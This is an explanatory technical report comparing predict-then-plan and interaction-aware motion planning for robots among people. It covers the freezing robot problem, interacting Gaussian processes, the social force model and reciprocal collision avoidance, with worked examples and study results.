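# Predict-then-plan versus interaction-aware planning for robots around people

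## What are the two ways of planning a robot's motion around people?

A robot moving among people has to plan its path while they are choosing theirs. Motion planning means computing where the robot will go over the next few seconds, and how fast. In an empty warehouse, this is mostly geometry. People make it harder because they have their own goals and change course when they see the robot coming. Delivery robots on pavements and automated cars joining motorways both face this problem.

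A robot can plan its motion around people in two broad ways. In predict-then-plan, it first forecasts people's motion and then plans its own path with the forecast held fixed. In interaction-aware planning, it plans with a model in which people's motion depends on the robot's.

The choice matters only where the robot and the people affect one another. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses a definition under which road users interact when their behaviour reflects the possibility that they both intend to occupy the same space at the same time in the near future. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights do not interact in this sense, because one has a green light while the other has a red. A plain forecast works well enough there, but less well on a slip road, where there is no light to determine who goes first.

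### States, trajectories and costs

A state is the position of a person or vehicle at one moment, and often its heading and speed as well. A trajectory is a sequence of states. Hagedorn, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) use these terms to define prediction and planning in *The Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning Automated Driving Systems*. Prediction takes the past trajectories of everyone in the scene, along with information such as the map and the traffic lights, and estimates a probability distribution over their future trajectories. In practice that distribution is often a handful of sample trajectories, each with a probability, since the same car may turn or go straight on. Planning takes the same inputs, usually along with the prediction, and returns a single trajectory for the robot.

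A forecast and a plan look alike but serve different purposes. The first version of the same review, *Rethinking Integration of Prediction and Planning in Deep Learning-Based Automated Driving Systems* (2023), points to two differences. A planner knows the robot's goal, while a predictor has to allow for several goals a stranger might have. The plan also has to be physically possible and safe because the robot will drive it, whereas the surrounding cars don't have to follow their forecast. Researchers therefore grade a forecast by how far it is from where people actually went, and a plan by things like collisions and jerky motion.

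Many planners choose among possible trajectories with a cost function, which assigns each one a number. Near-collisions, delay and harsh braking raise the number, and the planner picks the trajectory with the lowest total. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so higher is better. The robot's behavior depends heavily on how much weight each factor gets. A planner that penalizes closeness heavily and delay lightly will spend a lot of its time waiting.

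Robots rarely carry out a whole plan. In receding-horizon planning, the robot plans a few seconds ahead, executes the first step, and then plans again using new sensor readings. The driving planner in *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) works this way. It computes a plan many steps long, passes only the next target position to the controller for the steering, throttle and brakes, then takes a new observation and plans again.

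### Where the two methods part

A conventional automated car runs its software in a fixed order. Perception turns sensor readings into a model of the scene, prediction forecasts what other road users will do, planning picks a trajectory, and control follows it. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner called PDM-Closed, which has a very simple version of the middle two stages. Its only forecast is that all other road users will keep their present velocity. It then generates candidate trajectories along the lane at various target speeds, scores each one and selects the best. The paper's own planner builds on this design, with a first stage of fifteen candidates that combine five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three sideways positions a metre apart.

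Write *r* for a candidate trajectory of the robot, *h* for the forecast of the person, and *c* for the cost. Predict-then-plan then solves

minimise over *r*: *c*(*r*, *h*)

The forecast *h* is the same for every candidate motion. Suppose a robot car is trying to move into a gap in the next lane, and the forecast is that the driver behind the gap will keep a steady speed and close it. Every candidate that enters the gap then leads to a predicted collision, so the robot stays in its lane. The driver might well have slowed down for a car that had begun to move over, but the calculation has no term for that response.

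Interaction-aware planning changes one symbol:

minimise over *r*: *c*(*r*, *h*(*r*))

In interaction-aware planning, each candidate plan gets its own forecast of what people will do. If the robot starts to merge, the model may predict that the driver will brake; if it stays put, the model predicts that the driver will pass. The planner compares the combined futures of the robot and the person. Fifteen candidates need fifteen forecasts, which takes computing time. Unlike a constant-velocity forecast, the model also has to include an assumption about how people respond to robots.

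Predict-then-plan systems commonly use the robot's past trajectory to forecast how people will move, but the forecast doesn't account for what the robot is about to do. By replanning, a receding-horizon robot can detect within a fraction of a second that a driver has slowed and then use the space, but the forecast gives it no basis for choosing a move that would cause the driver to slow. Hagedorn and colleagues call the sequential order "inherently reactive" for this reason. Rhinehart and colleagues connect it to the freezing robot problem, in which a planner in a crowd rates every forward path as unsafe.

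### A model of how people choose

An interaction-aware planner needs some rule for *h*(*r*), and one common rule treats the person as noisily rational. A noisily rational person chooses actions with a probability that rises exponentially with their reward, so better actions are likelier but not certain. If *R*(*a*) is the person's reward for action *a*, then

P(*a*) = exp(β*R*(*a*)) / Σ exp(β*R*(*a′*))

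where the sum runs over all the actions *a′* open to the person. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, whatever its reward. As β grows, the model approaches a person who always takes the best action.

The odds between any two actions depend only on the difference in their rewards, multiplied by β. The model therefore predicts that small mistakes are common and serious ones are rare, which is a fair first description of most driving. The robot's actions affect these probabilities through *R*. When the robot moves into a gap, carrying straight on has a much lower reward for the driver behind, so the driver is more likely to brake.

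Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the rewards from recorded behaviour by searching for the reward function that best explains the choices people made. If drivers in the recordings regularly slowed down to keep their distance from the car in front, the method puts a high weight on distance.

### Five ways of joining prediction and planning

Research on automated driving uses a finer classification than the two-way split. Rhinehart and colleagues set out four patterns, named after who leads whom, and Hagedorn and colleagues extended the scheme to five. The scheme covers vehicles, and the first version of the Hagedorn review left out pedestrian forecasting because people on foot are less physically constrained than cars. But who responds to whom can be classified the same way on a pavement.

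"Human leader" is another name for predict-then-plan, in which the robot predicts how people will move and plans its own motion around them. In the review's example, a car trying to change lanes forecasts the motion of the car beside it, finds no plan that is comfortably safe under all the forecasts, and never changes lanes. Hagedorn and colleagues found predict-then-plan to be the most widely used approach, and Distelzweig and colleagues still described most existing systems this way in 2025. It is attractive in practice because engineers can build and test the predictor and the planner separately.

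A robot-leader system generates candidate plans for the robot and forecasts how everyone else would respond to each. In the same lane change, the system predicts that the other car will brake if the robot merges slowly, so the robot merges slowly. It has no plan for what to do if the other driver does not brake. For this reason, Hagedorn and colleagues warn of overconfident and aggressive driving. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that planners that fix the robot's whole trajectory in advance have the opposite fault, because they wait when it is uncertain whether an oncoming driver will yield. Both warnings can be right, since a fixed plan either relies on the predicted response or avoids relying on it, depending on how much confidence the planner assigns to its forecast.

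Joint optimisation plans the robot's and the other driver's actions together, choosing the combination with the lowest total cost. For the lane change, the planner finds that this cost is lowest when the other car brakes and the robot merges, so the robot starts to merge. This assumes that the other driver will brake, though they never agreed to. Hagedorn and colleagues consider the assumption sound where vehicles can communicate their intentions and negotiate, but mistaken elsewhere. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) notes that learned versions of joint optimisation rely heavily on diverse training data because they lack the human knowledge that engineers write into rule-based systems.

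In co-leader planning, the robot and the people around it influence each other, and the outcome stays uncertain. Rhinehart and colleagues give the example of a robot turning left across oncoming traffic without right of way. Before it moves, the robot has a plan ready for either response from the oncoming driver. It then edges into the junction, partly to prompt a reaction. If the driver slows, the robot turns; if not, it waits. *Driving is a Game* (2025), which proposes its own co-leader planner, argues that this approach avoids both the excessive caution of sequential systems and the overconfidence of joint ones. Hagedorn and colleagues rate the approach as the most capable in theory, though they found only a few systems that meet its requirements.

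In an implicit system, a single neural network learns to imitate recorded drivers. It takes in the scene and outputs a trajectory, with no separate forecast for engineers to inspect. When the car ahead brakes, a human driver brakes too, having foreseen that the distance will shrink. A network that copies the braking behaves as if it had made the same forecast. Engineers have to test the network to find out whether it also captures how others would respond to the robot.

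Robot leader, joint optimisation and co-leader are forms of interaction-aware planning that differ in how much they rely on the person's response. The boundaries between them are not sharp. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that a robot-leader planner becomes joint optimisation once its cost function also includes the other driver's outcome.

### The merge game

Game theorists write an encounter as a payoff table, which lists what each side gets for every combination of actions. Lin and Tian (2025), in *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, illustrate this with a two-car merge in which one car may yield or accelerate. In their table, that car does better by yielding whatever the other car does, so it needs no forecast. They note that such clear-cut cases are rare in real traffic.

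The merge game is harder to solve. A robot car and a human driver are heading for the same gap, and each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff and the second is the person's.

| | Person waits (yields) | Person goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot goes** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |
| **Robot waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Each side would like to go first. Going second is still better than a stand-off, and a collision is far worse than anything else.

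If a predict-then-plan robot forecasts that the driver will keep going, it considers only the right-hand column. Going has a payoff of −10 and waiting has a payoff of 1, so the robot waits. The driver then goes, as forecast. A driver who was willing to yield would also have gone once the robot waited, so the robot can never learn from its own experience that the gap was available. Its caution comes from the forecast, and a robot that had forecast that the driver would yield would have gone.

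An interaction-aware robot considers each row in turn, working out how the driver would respond to that action. If the robot goes, the driver gets 1 for yielding and −10 for carrying on, so the driver yields and the robot gets 3. If the robot waits, the driver gets 3 for going and 0 for waiting, so the driver goes and the robot gets 1. The robot therefore goes, although the same rewards led it to wait before. This reasoning assumes that the driver sees the robot's move in time to respond, and it matters who moves first in such a game.

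Modelling the driver's response does not always make the robot bolder. Suppose the driver is noisily rational. With β = 1, the driver yields more than 99.9% of the time when the robot goes, so going is worth almost 3 to the robot on average, against about 0.95 for waiting. With β = 0.1, the driver yields only 75% of the time. Going is then worth about −0.25 and waiting about 0.57, so the interaction-aware robot waits too. The better choice changes near β = 0.135, where the driver yields about 82% of the time, so a modest error in estimating β can make the robot enter a gap when it should have waited.

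In the table, the payoffs add up to 4 whenever one side goes and the other gives way, so if the robot goes first instead of waiting, it gains 2 points and the driver loses 2. The rest of this report considers when the robot's move will make the driver yield, and when it is fair for the robot to act on that expectation.

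## Why does a robot that only predicts people freeze in a crowd?

In the merge game, the predict-then-plan robot waited because it predicted that the driver would be in the gap. A crowd has many gaps, and if the robot predicts that people will fill all of them, it has nowhere to go. Trautman and Krause described this freezing robot problem in 2010, and Trautman gave the full argument in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (2013) and tested it in a busy cafeteria. A frozen robot may stop altogether or make needless detours. Trautman counts both as failures because a path through the crowd usually exists.

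### How the free space disappears

Predictions of where a person will walk become less certain further into the future. Suppose the robot knows a person's exact position, but its estimate of their velocity has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second. After five seconds, the standard deviation of their predicted position is 1.5 metres. A region with a 95% chance of containing them then extends about 3 metres to either side of the expected position, enough to block a corridor six metres wide. With several people, these regions merge, and every path forward crosses at least one of them.

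The obvious remedy is to make the predictions less uncertain. Some researchers before Trautman built more detailed models of how individuals walk. Du Toit and Burdick capped the uncertainty at the level of the sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would soon replan with new measurements. Both approaches help when the crowd is sparse.

Trautman's argument against relying on them takes the remedy to its limit. Suppose the robot knows every person's path exactly. With *n* people on known paths *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, its problem becomes

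minimise over *r*: *c*(*r*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ)

Each extra person takes up space without freeing any, so the robot's best available path can only stay as good or get worse as *n* grows. Once people's known paths fill the area, every path the robot could take is poor. A vaguer forecast wouldn't help. A robot that knows people's paths could always ignore them, so on average it does at least as well as one that doesn't know them.

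A robot can freeze even when the crowd isn't dense. If it must stay half a metre from everybody, it can't pass between two people walking less than a metre apart. A few friends walking shoulder to shoulder can therefore block a corridor, even though they would step aside.

An "exact" forecast here gives the paths people would take if the robot had no effect on them. A forecast that also included how they would step aside for each robot path would be *h*(*r*), and a planner using it would already be interaction-aware. The argument is therefore about using the same forecast for every robot path, however good that forecast is.

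People get through crowds because they make room for one another. In overhead video that Trautman studied of a university doorway in Zurich, a person walks up through a group coming down. The others shift to either side, and the person walks through a gap that didn't exist a moment earlier. A planner that searches only for existing gaps can't find that path.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman considered two ways to put this mutual adjustment into a planner. One was to forecast the crowd's motion given the robot's path. He rejected it for crowds because a model in which everyone gives way to the robot would produce an "obnoxious" and possibly dangerous machine. He chose instead to treat the robot as one more walker and forecast everyone's paths together. His model, interacting Gaussian processes (IGP), gives each combination of paths the probability

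p(*r*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ | *z*) = (1/*Z*) · ψ(*r*, *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ) · p(*r* | *z*) · p(*h*₁ | *z*) · … · p(*h*ₙ | *z*)

Here *z* is the motion observed so far, and *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each p term is a separate Gaussian process forecast for one agent, a probability distribution over whole smooth paths. Trautman fitted the Gaussian processes to recorded tracks of people walking. The calculation treats a destination as a slightly noisy measurement of the agent's final position.

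The term ψ connects the agents by penalising paths that come too close. For every pair of agents at every time step, it contains a factor

1 − α exp(−*d*² / 2*w*²)

where *d* is the distance between the two, *w* sets the safety margin and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α = 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if two agents are in the same spot, 0.40 if they are *w* apart and 0.99 at three times that distance. The factors multiply, so a pair that stays *w* apart for ten steps cuts the probability of the whole combination to about one ten-thousandth.

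At each step of receding-horizon planning, the robot looks for the most probable combination of paths and follows its own path in that combination. This makes planning a form of inference, the estimation of unknown quantities from data. The planner needs no separate cost function, because p(*r* | *z*) already favours paths towards the robot's goal and ψ makes paths too close to people less probable. Trautman approximated the distribution by sampling many sets of paths from the separate forecasts, one path per agent, and weighting each set by ψ, which gives almost no weight to sets containing a collision.

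The model also predicts that people avoiding each other will each move aside, because the penalty for leaving the expected path in a Gaussian forecast grows with the square of the deviation. Suppose the robot and a person need one extra metre between them. If one of them moves the whole metre, the penalty is proportional to 1. If each moves half a metre, it is proportional to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the shared move is more probable.

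The split is even only if both forecasts are equally certain. If the forecast of the person is vaguer than the forecast of the robot, the person moves further in the most probable combination, in proportion to the variances. The planner can then rely heavily on the person's cooperation because it has little information about them. Joint optimisation has the same weakness. Trautman answers that observations eventually override the assumption of cooperation. As the robot approaches someone who isn't moving aside, the evidence against cooperation builds up and the robot goes around, but only if it still has the time and space.

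A later version, multi-goal IGP, allows for several possible destinations. A person in a cafeteria may be going to the pizza counter or the drinks machine, so the model mixes forecasts for different sequences of stops and gives more weight to those that better fit the person's motion so far. For remote-controlled robots, Trautman also proposed adding the operator's intended path to the product, along with a term that favours robot paths close to it.

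### The dining hall study

Trautman first tried IGP on ten scenes from the Zurich video, giving the planner the same start and goal as a real pedestrian. A planner without the cooperation term took paths about 9% longer on average. But the people on film had made room for the pedestrian, so the replay couldn't show whether anyone would make room for a robot.

He then took a wheeled Pioneer 3-DX robot to Caltech's Chandler dining hall at lunchtime. It had a frame roughly the size of a human torso, a sun hat, and a tablet for a face. It had to travel six metres through a 20-square-metre area between the food counters, at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Overhead cameras tracked the diners, who had no training or script, though signs at the entrances warned them about the robot. To keep replanning about ten times a second, multi-goal IGP modelled only the five people most likely to collide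 with the robot.

The study compared IGP and multi-goal IGP with two other planners and with human drivers:

- The noncooperative planner used the multi-goal forecasts without the cooperation term. It predicted the most probable path for each person and planned around those paths, so it was a predict-then-plan system.
- The reactive planner drove in a straight line and changed only its speed, choosing the fastest speed with an acceptably low probability of collision over the next half-second.
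- Six people drove the robot by remote control, for a total of 85 runs.

Trautman followed the robot on every run and pressed an emergency stop if a collision with a person or a wall seemed imminent. He counted the runs he stopped as unsafe. The last column below, calculated from his counts, roughly adjusts for differences in crowd density.

| Planner | Runs | Unsafe | Unsafe, adjusted to the same mix of crowd densities |
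|---|---|---|---|
| Noncooperative | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| IGP | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Multi-goal IGP | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The study's other runs were 80 reactive and 85 human, for a total of 488. Trautman reports that the noncooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as multi-goal IGP. However, it also faced denser crowds, with about 46% of its runs in the four densest bands, compared with 19% for multi-goal IGP. Applying each planner's failure rate in each band to the noncooperative planner's mix of crowds reduces the ratio to about two. The adjusted figures are approximate because some bands contain only two or three runs, but the advantage of modelling cooperation remains.

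Plain IGP was safer than the noncooperative planner even though it had less detailed forecasts of where individuals were going. This result is the study's most direct support for the freezing argument.

The reactive planner failed above 0.55 people per square metre. In a dense crowd, it barely moved until enough people had left for it to cross. Multi-goal IGP was nearly as quick as the human drivers at most densities. The noncooperative planner also had respectable times, but only on the 40 completed runs in the comparison, and in most of those the crowd happened to leave an opening.

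All five multi-goal IGP runs in the two highest density bands ended in an emergency stop, while the human drivers never needed one at any density. This safety record doesn't support Trautman's description, in his summary, of multi-goal IGP as comparable to human drivers at densities near 1 person per square metre. Trautman himself reports that all the autonomous planners he compared for safety consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder.

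Several features of the study limit how far the result applies elsewhere. Trautman designed the planner and judged when a collision was imminent, and his presence a few metres from the robot may have changed how diners behaved. Many of the noncooperative planner's failures happened when it crept along a wall to avoid the crowd and couldn't steer precisely enough, so it might have had fewer in an open square. The multi-goal IGP robot kept turning on the spot when blocked, while the reactive robot stood still. Diners could more easily see that the turning robot was switched on and trying to get past, which may account for some of the difference between the two.

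### Steering away early

A robot can avoid some freezing without modelling cooperation. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where the robot is likely to freeze and turns it away before it gets there. The method picks out the pedestrians whose motion will bring them close to the robot, predicts their positions by assuming each walks in a straight line, and draws the smallest convex region around those positions. If the robot is about to enter this region, it makes a small turn to avoid it, preferably passing behind the nearest person.

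In a simulated corridor with 15 pedestrians, a robot using Frozone with a learned collision-avoidance policy reached its goal in 60% of attempts, compared with 10% to 40% for three other methods. The methods differed most in how often the robot froze, defined as being stuck or oscillating for more than ten seconds. When a pedestrian started three metres away, walked straight at the robot and stopped in front of it, the robot froze every time with the other three methods and never with Frozone.

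That test involved one pedestrian, with free space on either side. It shows that reacting late can cause a robot to freeze, and that turning earlier can prevent it. But turning early requires free space, and Trautman's argument concerns crowds that have none. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation. Above 1 person per square metre, their system hands control to the learned policy. They also tested it on two real robots, but described those results only in general terms and noted that people's cooperation had made the task easier.

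### Whether more accurate forecasts help

If robots freeze because they hold the forecast fixed, better accuracy alone should bring limited gains. Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023), in *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, tested this on a self-balancing robot in a space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres, keeping the planner the same and changing only the forecasting model. One version assumed that people would keep their present velocity. Two others used S-GAN, a neural network that was trained on recorded pedestrians and predicts everyone's motion jointly, including the robot's. One of these drew a single sample of the future and the other drew twenty.

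When three people walked naturally around the robot, the average prediction error was 39 centimetres for the constant-velocity model and 26 centimetres for the twenty-sample network. The network was also more accurate when a person ignored the robot or suddenly turned back. Yet the researchers found no statistically significant improvement in the robot's distance from people or in its time to reach the goal. The 10 or 20 trials per condition could have been too few to detect a moderate benefit.

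The gain in accuracy may also be smaller than it looks. In their simulations, Poddar and colleagues scored each set of samples by the one closest to what happened. If they scored the lab trials the same way, 26 centimetres is the error of the best sample, which the robot couldn't have identified in advance. The single-sample network had an error of 36 centimetres, and it did worse than constant velocity when people ignored the robot or turned back.

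They offer another explanation, based on interaction. The network's forecast of the crowd assumes a particular path for the robot. When the planner chooses a different path, that forecast may no longer hold. They added a penalty to keep the robot close to the path the network had assumed, but other terms in the planner's objective sometimes outweighed it.

A larger experiment found the same lack of benefit. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, studied 80 people at the University of Michigan and LAAS-CNRS in Toulouse. Pairs of participants built towers from coloured blocks in a 3.5-metre square while a robot travelled between the same workstations. Each pair encountered five versions of the robot. The first ignored people, the second assumed they would stand still, and the third assumed they would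 move at constant velocity. The fourth used a neural network to forecast the motion of the people and the robot together, and the fifth used CoHAN, a joint-optimisation planner.

Team productivity, measured by how quickly the people and the robot reached their goals, was slightly lower when prediction error was lower. It was higher with the robot that ignored people than with either of the models that allowed for interaction. This is a poor reason to build robots that ignore people, because that robot moved at up to 0.3 metres per second without slowing for anyone, so participants had to avoid it. They also reported more discomfort around it than around the robot with the neural network.

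Part of the problem is how researchers measure accuracy. Average error treats all misses of the same distance alike. But if the robot underestimates how fast someone is walking, it may decide it has time to cross in front of them, while an equally large error in another direction may do no harm. Stratton and colleagues found that forecasts with the same average error varied widely in how well they predicted people's speed and direction. This is evidence against using average error to judge forecasts for navigation, but it doesn't show whether a forecast that got the important details right would help.

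### When people do not make room

IGP works around the freezing problem by assuming that people will help avoid collisions. Stratton and colleagues measured whether they did, using a score that is positive when a person or robot moves to avoid a coming collision, zero when they do nothing and negative when they move towards a more direct collision. In Toulouse, the average was 0.18 for the robot and 0.02 for the participants. In Michigan, it was 0.03 for the robot and −0.04 for the participants, who on average made collisions slightly more likely.

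CoHAN assumes that both sides cooperate equally. In Michigan, its average prediction error was 1.51 metres, worse than the 1.44 metres from assuming that people would stand still. In Toulouse, where people cooperated a little more, its error was 0.95 metres. The neural network handled the difference better, perhaps because its training data included people who didn't cooperate equally.

The Toulouse robot weighed 227 kilograms and the Michigan robot 24.5. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people found the smaller robot easier to ignore, though they can't separate its size from other differences between the sites. Michigan participants often reached around the robot to place their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck near a workstation and blocked the person who needed to work there. Trautman had a similar problem at Caltech with the first version of his robot, which had a single thin camera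 arm. Diners hardly noticed it once the crowd exceeded about 0.3 people per square metre, so he added the torso-sized frame to make it more visible. The cooperation in his study therefore depended partly on how the robot looked, which IGP doesn't represent.

Simulations can hide this problem by making people too accommodating. Poddar and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated pedestrians avoided collisions so readily that a robot was safer when it made no effort to avoid them. *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026) avoids this by using simulated people who avoid one another but never react to the robot, which is a fair test of whether a planner can manage without their help. But with 20 people in a 12-by-12-metre area, the density was only about 0.14 people per square metre, so the robot usually had gaps to use. Results at higher densities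 are hard to compare because, as *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out, many demonstrations in dense crowds don't report controlled densities.

Tests among the public are rarer. In *HiCrowd* (2026), researchers sent a robot across a crowded area of a science museum 20 times during a holiday. It often had to get around about ten people, and the researchers saw no collisions or freezing. For safety, the robot drove itself only while a supervisor held its handle, so visitors may have been making room for the supervisor walking beside it.

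## Can one model of walking people both predict them and steer the robot?

Interacting Gaussian processes forecast the robot and the people together, and the robot follows its own part of the forecast. The social force model, which is older and simpler, can also both predict people and steer the robot. *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (Helbing and Molnár, 1995) describes people as walking as if forces pushed them. A social force is a person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, written as an acceleration.

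### One step of the social force model

Each person accelerates towards a desired velocity and away from other people and walls:

d*v*/d*t* = (*v*₀*e* − *v*)/τ + Σ*f* + Σ*g* + ξ

Here *v* is the person's velocity, *e* is the direction of the next point on their route, and *v*₀ is their preferred walking speed. The relaxation time τ sets how quickly they return to that speed and direction after a disturbance. Each *f* is a push away from one other person, each *g* is a push away from the nearest part of one wall, and ξ is random variation. The full model also includes attractions, for instance to friends or shop windows.

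In Helbing and Molnár's simulations, the average desired speed was 1.34 metres per second and τ was half a second. The push from a person standing still at distance *d* metres was 7 exp(−*d*/0.3) metres per second squared, which is 0.25 at one metre and 1.3 at half a metre. People outside a 200-degree field of view had half the effect.

Walkers also leave room for the steps someone else is about to take. For a moving person, the model therefore replaces *d* with

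*b* = ½ √((*d* + *d′*)² − *s*²)

where *s* is the distance the other person will cover in the next two seconds, and *d′* is the distance to the spot they will have reached. The push is 7 exp(−*b*/0.3) multiplied by the rate at which *b* changes with the walker's own position, and it points in the direction in which *b* grows fastest.

Suppose two people three metres apart walk straight at each other at 1.34 metres per second. Then *s* is 2.68 metres, *d′* is 0.32 metres and *b* is 0.98 metres. At this distance, *b* grows by 1.69 metres for each extra metre between them, so the push on each person is 7 × 0.038 × 1.69 = 0.45 metres per second squared, directly backwards. Both are already walking at their desired velocity, so the first term in the equation is zero. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, each slows to 1.29 metres per second and moves forward 13 centimetres. This leaves them 2.74 metres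 apart, and the push rises to 1.8 metres per second squared.

Neither person has turned, because the push acts along the line between them. If they start 20 centimetres out of line, the first step gives a backward push of 0.34 and a sideways push of 0.11. The sideways pushes point in opposite directions, so the two begin to walk round each other. The random term is there partly to settle exact ties, such as whether to pass an obstacle on the left or the right.

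The model reproduces much of how real crowds behave. In the simulations, people walking in opposite directions along a ten-metre-wide walkway formed about four lanes, and opposing groups at a narrow door took turns to pass. Each simulated walker responds only to the forces of the moment, so neither pattern is planned.

### Using the forces twice

To use the model as a predictor, a robot adds itself to the simulation as one more body and runs the simulation once for each path it might take. People's simulated motion changes with the path, which gives the *h*(*r*) that interaction-aware planning requires.

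To use the model as a planner, the robot calculates the forces on itself and moves accordingly. It doesn't compare candidate paths, so the method needs very little computation.

Using one model both to predict people and to steer the robot assumes that people will avoid the robot as they avoid one another. In the example with the 20-centimetre offset, the robot and the person would move aside at the same rate, so the robot would need to make only half of the sideways movement. The robot can head for a space that is currently too narrow because the model predicts that the person will help widen it. The predictions used by the predict-then-plan robot in the dining hall study did not include people making room for it.

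Steering by forces fails where the forces cancel out. If the robot's goal is directly behind a wall, the pull towards it is at most 1.34/0.5 = 2.68 metres per second squared. The push from a wall in Helbing and Molnár's simulations was 50 exp(−*d*/0.2), which equals the pull at 59 centimetres. A robot using these values would stop there for good. Simulated pedestrians avoid this because the model gives them a route with corner points around the obstacles. A robot can plan such a route from a map, but the map won't show a group of people who have stopped to talk.

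Two agents exactly in line can also stop, facing each other. Or they may both step to the same side, correct themselves and meet again, a problem known as the reciprocal dance. In *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance*, Zhou, Piao and colleagues (2025) blame the dance on the model's short-sightedness.

### Where the parameters come from

So far, researchers have mostly estimated the strength and range of the forces from recordings of people among other people. Johansson, Helbing and Shukla (2008), in *Specification of a Microscopic Pedestrian Model by Evolutionary Adjustment*, used overhead video from Budapest and Stuttgart. They took one recorded person at a time and simulated that person's next 1.5 seconds while everyone else moved as in the video. The error was the distance between the simulated and real end positions, divided by the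 distance the person had walked.

With no social forces, the error was 66%. A simple force that depended on distance and viewing angle reduced it only to 60%, while a version that also used both people's velocities reduced it to 39%. These figures make the model look better at forecasting than it is, because they average only the middle 30% of the errors. The simulation also took each person's goal from the end of their recorded track, which a robot watching a stranger wouldn't have.

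For each video, many combinations of strength and range fitted almost equally well. The best range for the simple force was 1.65 metres, plus or minus 1.01. Kretz, Lohmiller and Sukennik (2018) write in *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model* that most of the parameters have no direct meaning and that a single one can affect many aspects of walking, which explains part of the difficulty. Two settings that match the same video may therefore give different predictions of how soon someone will step aside.

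None of these recordings shows how people react to a robot. In the experiment in Toulouse and Michigan, participants did little or nothing to avoid collisions with the robot. If a robot's model assumes that such people will do as much to avoid a collision as the robot does, the robot will move aside too little or too late.

### Taking exactly half of the avoidance

Reciprocal velocity obstacles make explicit the assumption that agents share responsibility for avoiding collisions. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision within a chosen time. Early methods kept each robot's velocity outside that set and treated everyone else as moving objects that don't react. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) instead assumes that the other agents are making a similar calculation.

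The later version, optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), finds the smallest change in the two agents' relative velocity that would prevent a collision and assigns half to each. Suppose a robot and a person, each with a radius of half a metre, are five metres apart and closing head-on at two metres per second. The smallest sufficient change is 0.4 metres per second, mostly sideways, so each changes velocity by 0.2. With several people nearby, each one rules out some of the robot's velocities, and the robot picks the remaining velocity closest to its preferred one. The University of North Carolina's project page reports that this takes a few milliseconds even for thousands of simulated agents.

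If the person keeps walking straight, the robot's 0.2 isn't enough. The robot can make up the difference when it recalculates, but by then it has less room. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) credits the reciprocal rule with removing the oscillations of earlier velocity-obstacle methods, and cites a comparison in which variants still deadlocked in symmetric situations. But Zhou and colleagues include ORCA among the methods prone to the reciprocal dance. Both descriptions can be right, because the original guarantee of smooth motion assumes that everyone follows the rule, and people may not.

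In *AVOCADO*, Martinez-Baselga, Sebastián and colleagues (2024) keep ORCA's geometry but drop the equal split. They assume a person will make a fraction α of the change, which leaves 1 − α to the robot. The method is ORCA when α = 0.5, and when α = 0 the robot in the example makes the whole change of 0.4 metres per second.

The robot estimates α for each person from their measured position and velocity, and updates it every 0.05 seconds. The update rule has two stable states, so the estimate tends to settle towards "cooperative" or "uncooperative". It also helps the robot get out of symmetric stand-offs. In simulations that mixed cooperative and uncooperative agents, AVOCADO reached its goal more often and faster than existing planners, and the researchers also ran it on real robots among people in tight spaces. However, AVOCADO chooses only its next velocity and doesn't plan a sequence of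 moves.

### Putting the model inside an optimisation

A robot can look further ahead by making ORCA part of a larger planning problem. Samavi, Han and colleagues did this in SICNav, a receding-horizon planner they introduced in 2023. In the notation used earlier, it solves

minimise over *r*: *c*(*r*, *h*), where each person's *h* is their ORCA response to *r*

SICNav treats planning as a set of nested optimisation problems. The outer problem is to choose the robot's path, and each inner problem is to work out what one person would do in response. SICNav solves them together by replacing each inner problem with the mathematical conditions that the person's best choice must satisfy.

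ORCA then models only the people, so the robot doesn't have to do exactly half of the avoiding. It can also choose a move now for the response that move will cause a second later. With force-based steering, by contrast, the robot and the people all react only to the present.

A successor, SICNav-Diffusion (2025), starts from a neural network's forecast of everyone's paths. The inner problem then adjusts those paths so they don't collide with one another or with the robot's plan. This makes the planner less dependent on ORCA for estimating where people want to go, but it still assumes they will avoid the robot.

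Planning this way also takes far more computation than ORCA alone. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues write that optimising planners often reduce computation by planning less far ahead or including fewer people, which can bring back dead ends and oscillation. They add that if such a planner uses a learned model of people, its collision avoidance is only as good as the model's predictions.

### Learning from people who always give way

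Many recent crowd-navigation robots use a learned policy, a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movement commands. Reinforcement learning trains this network in a simulator, gradually making actions that earn more reward more likely. The simulated people usually follow social forces or ORCA.

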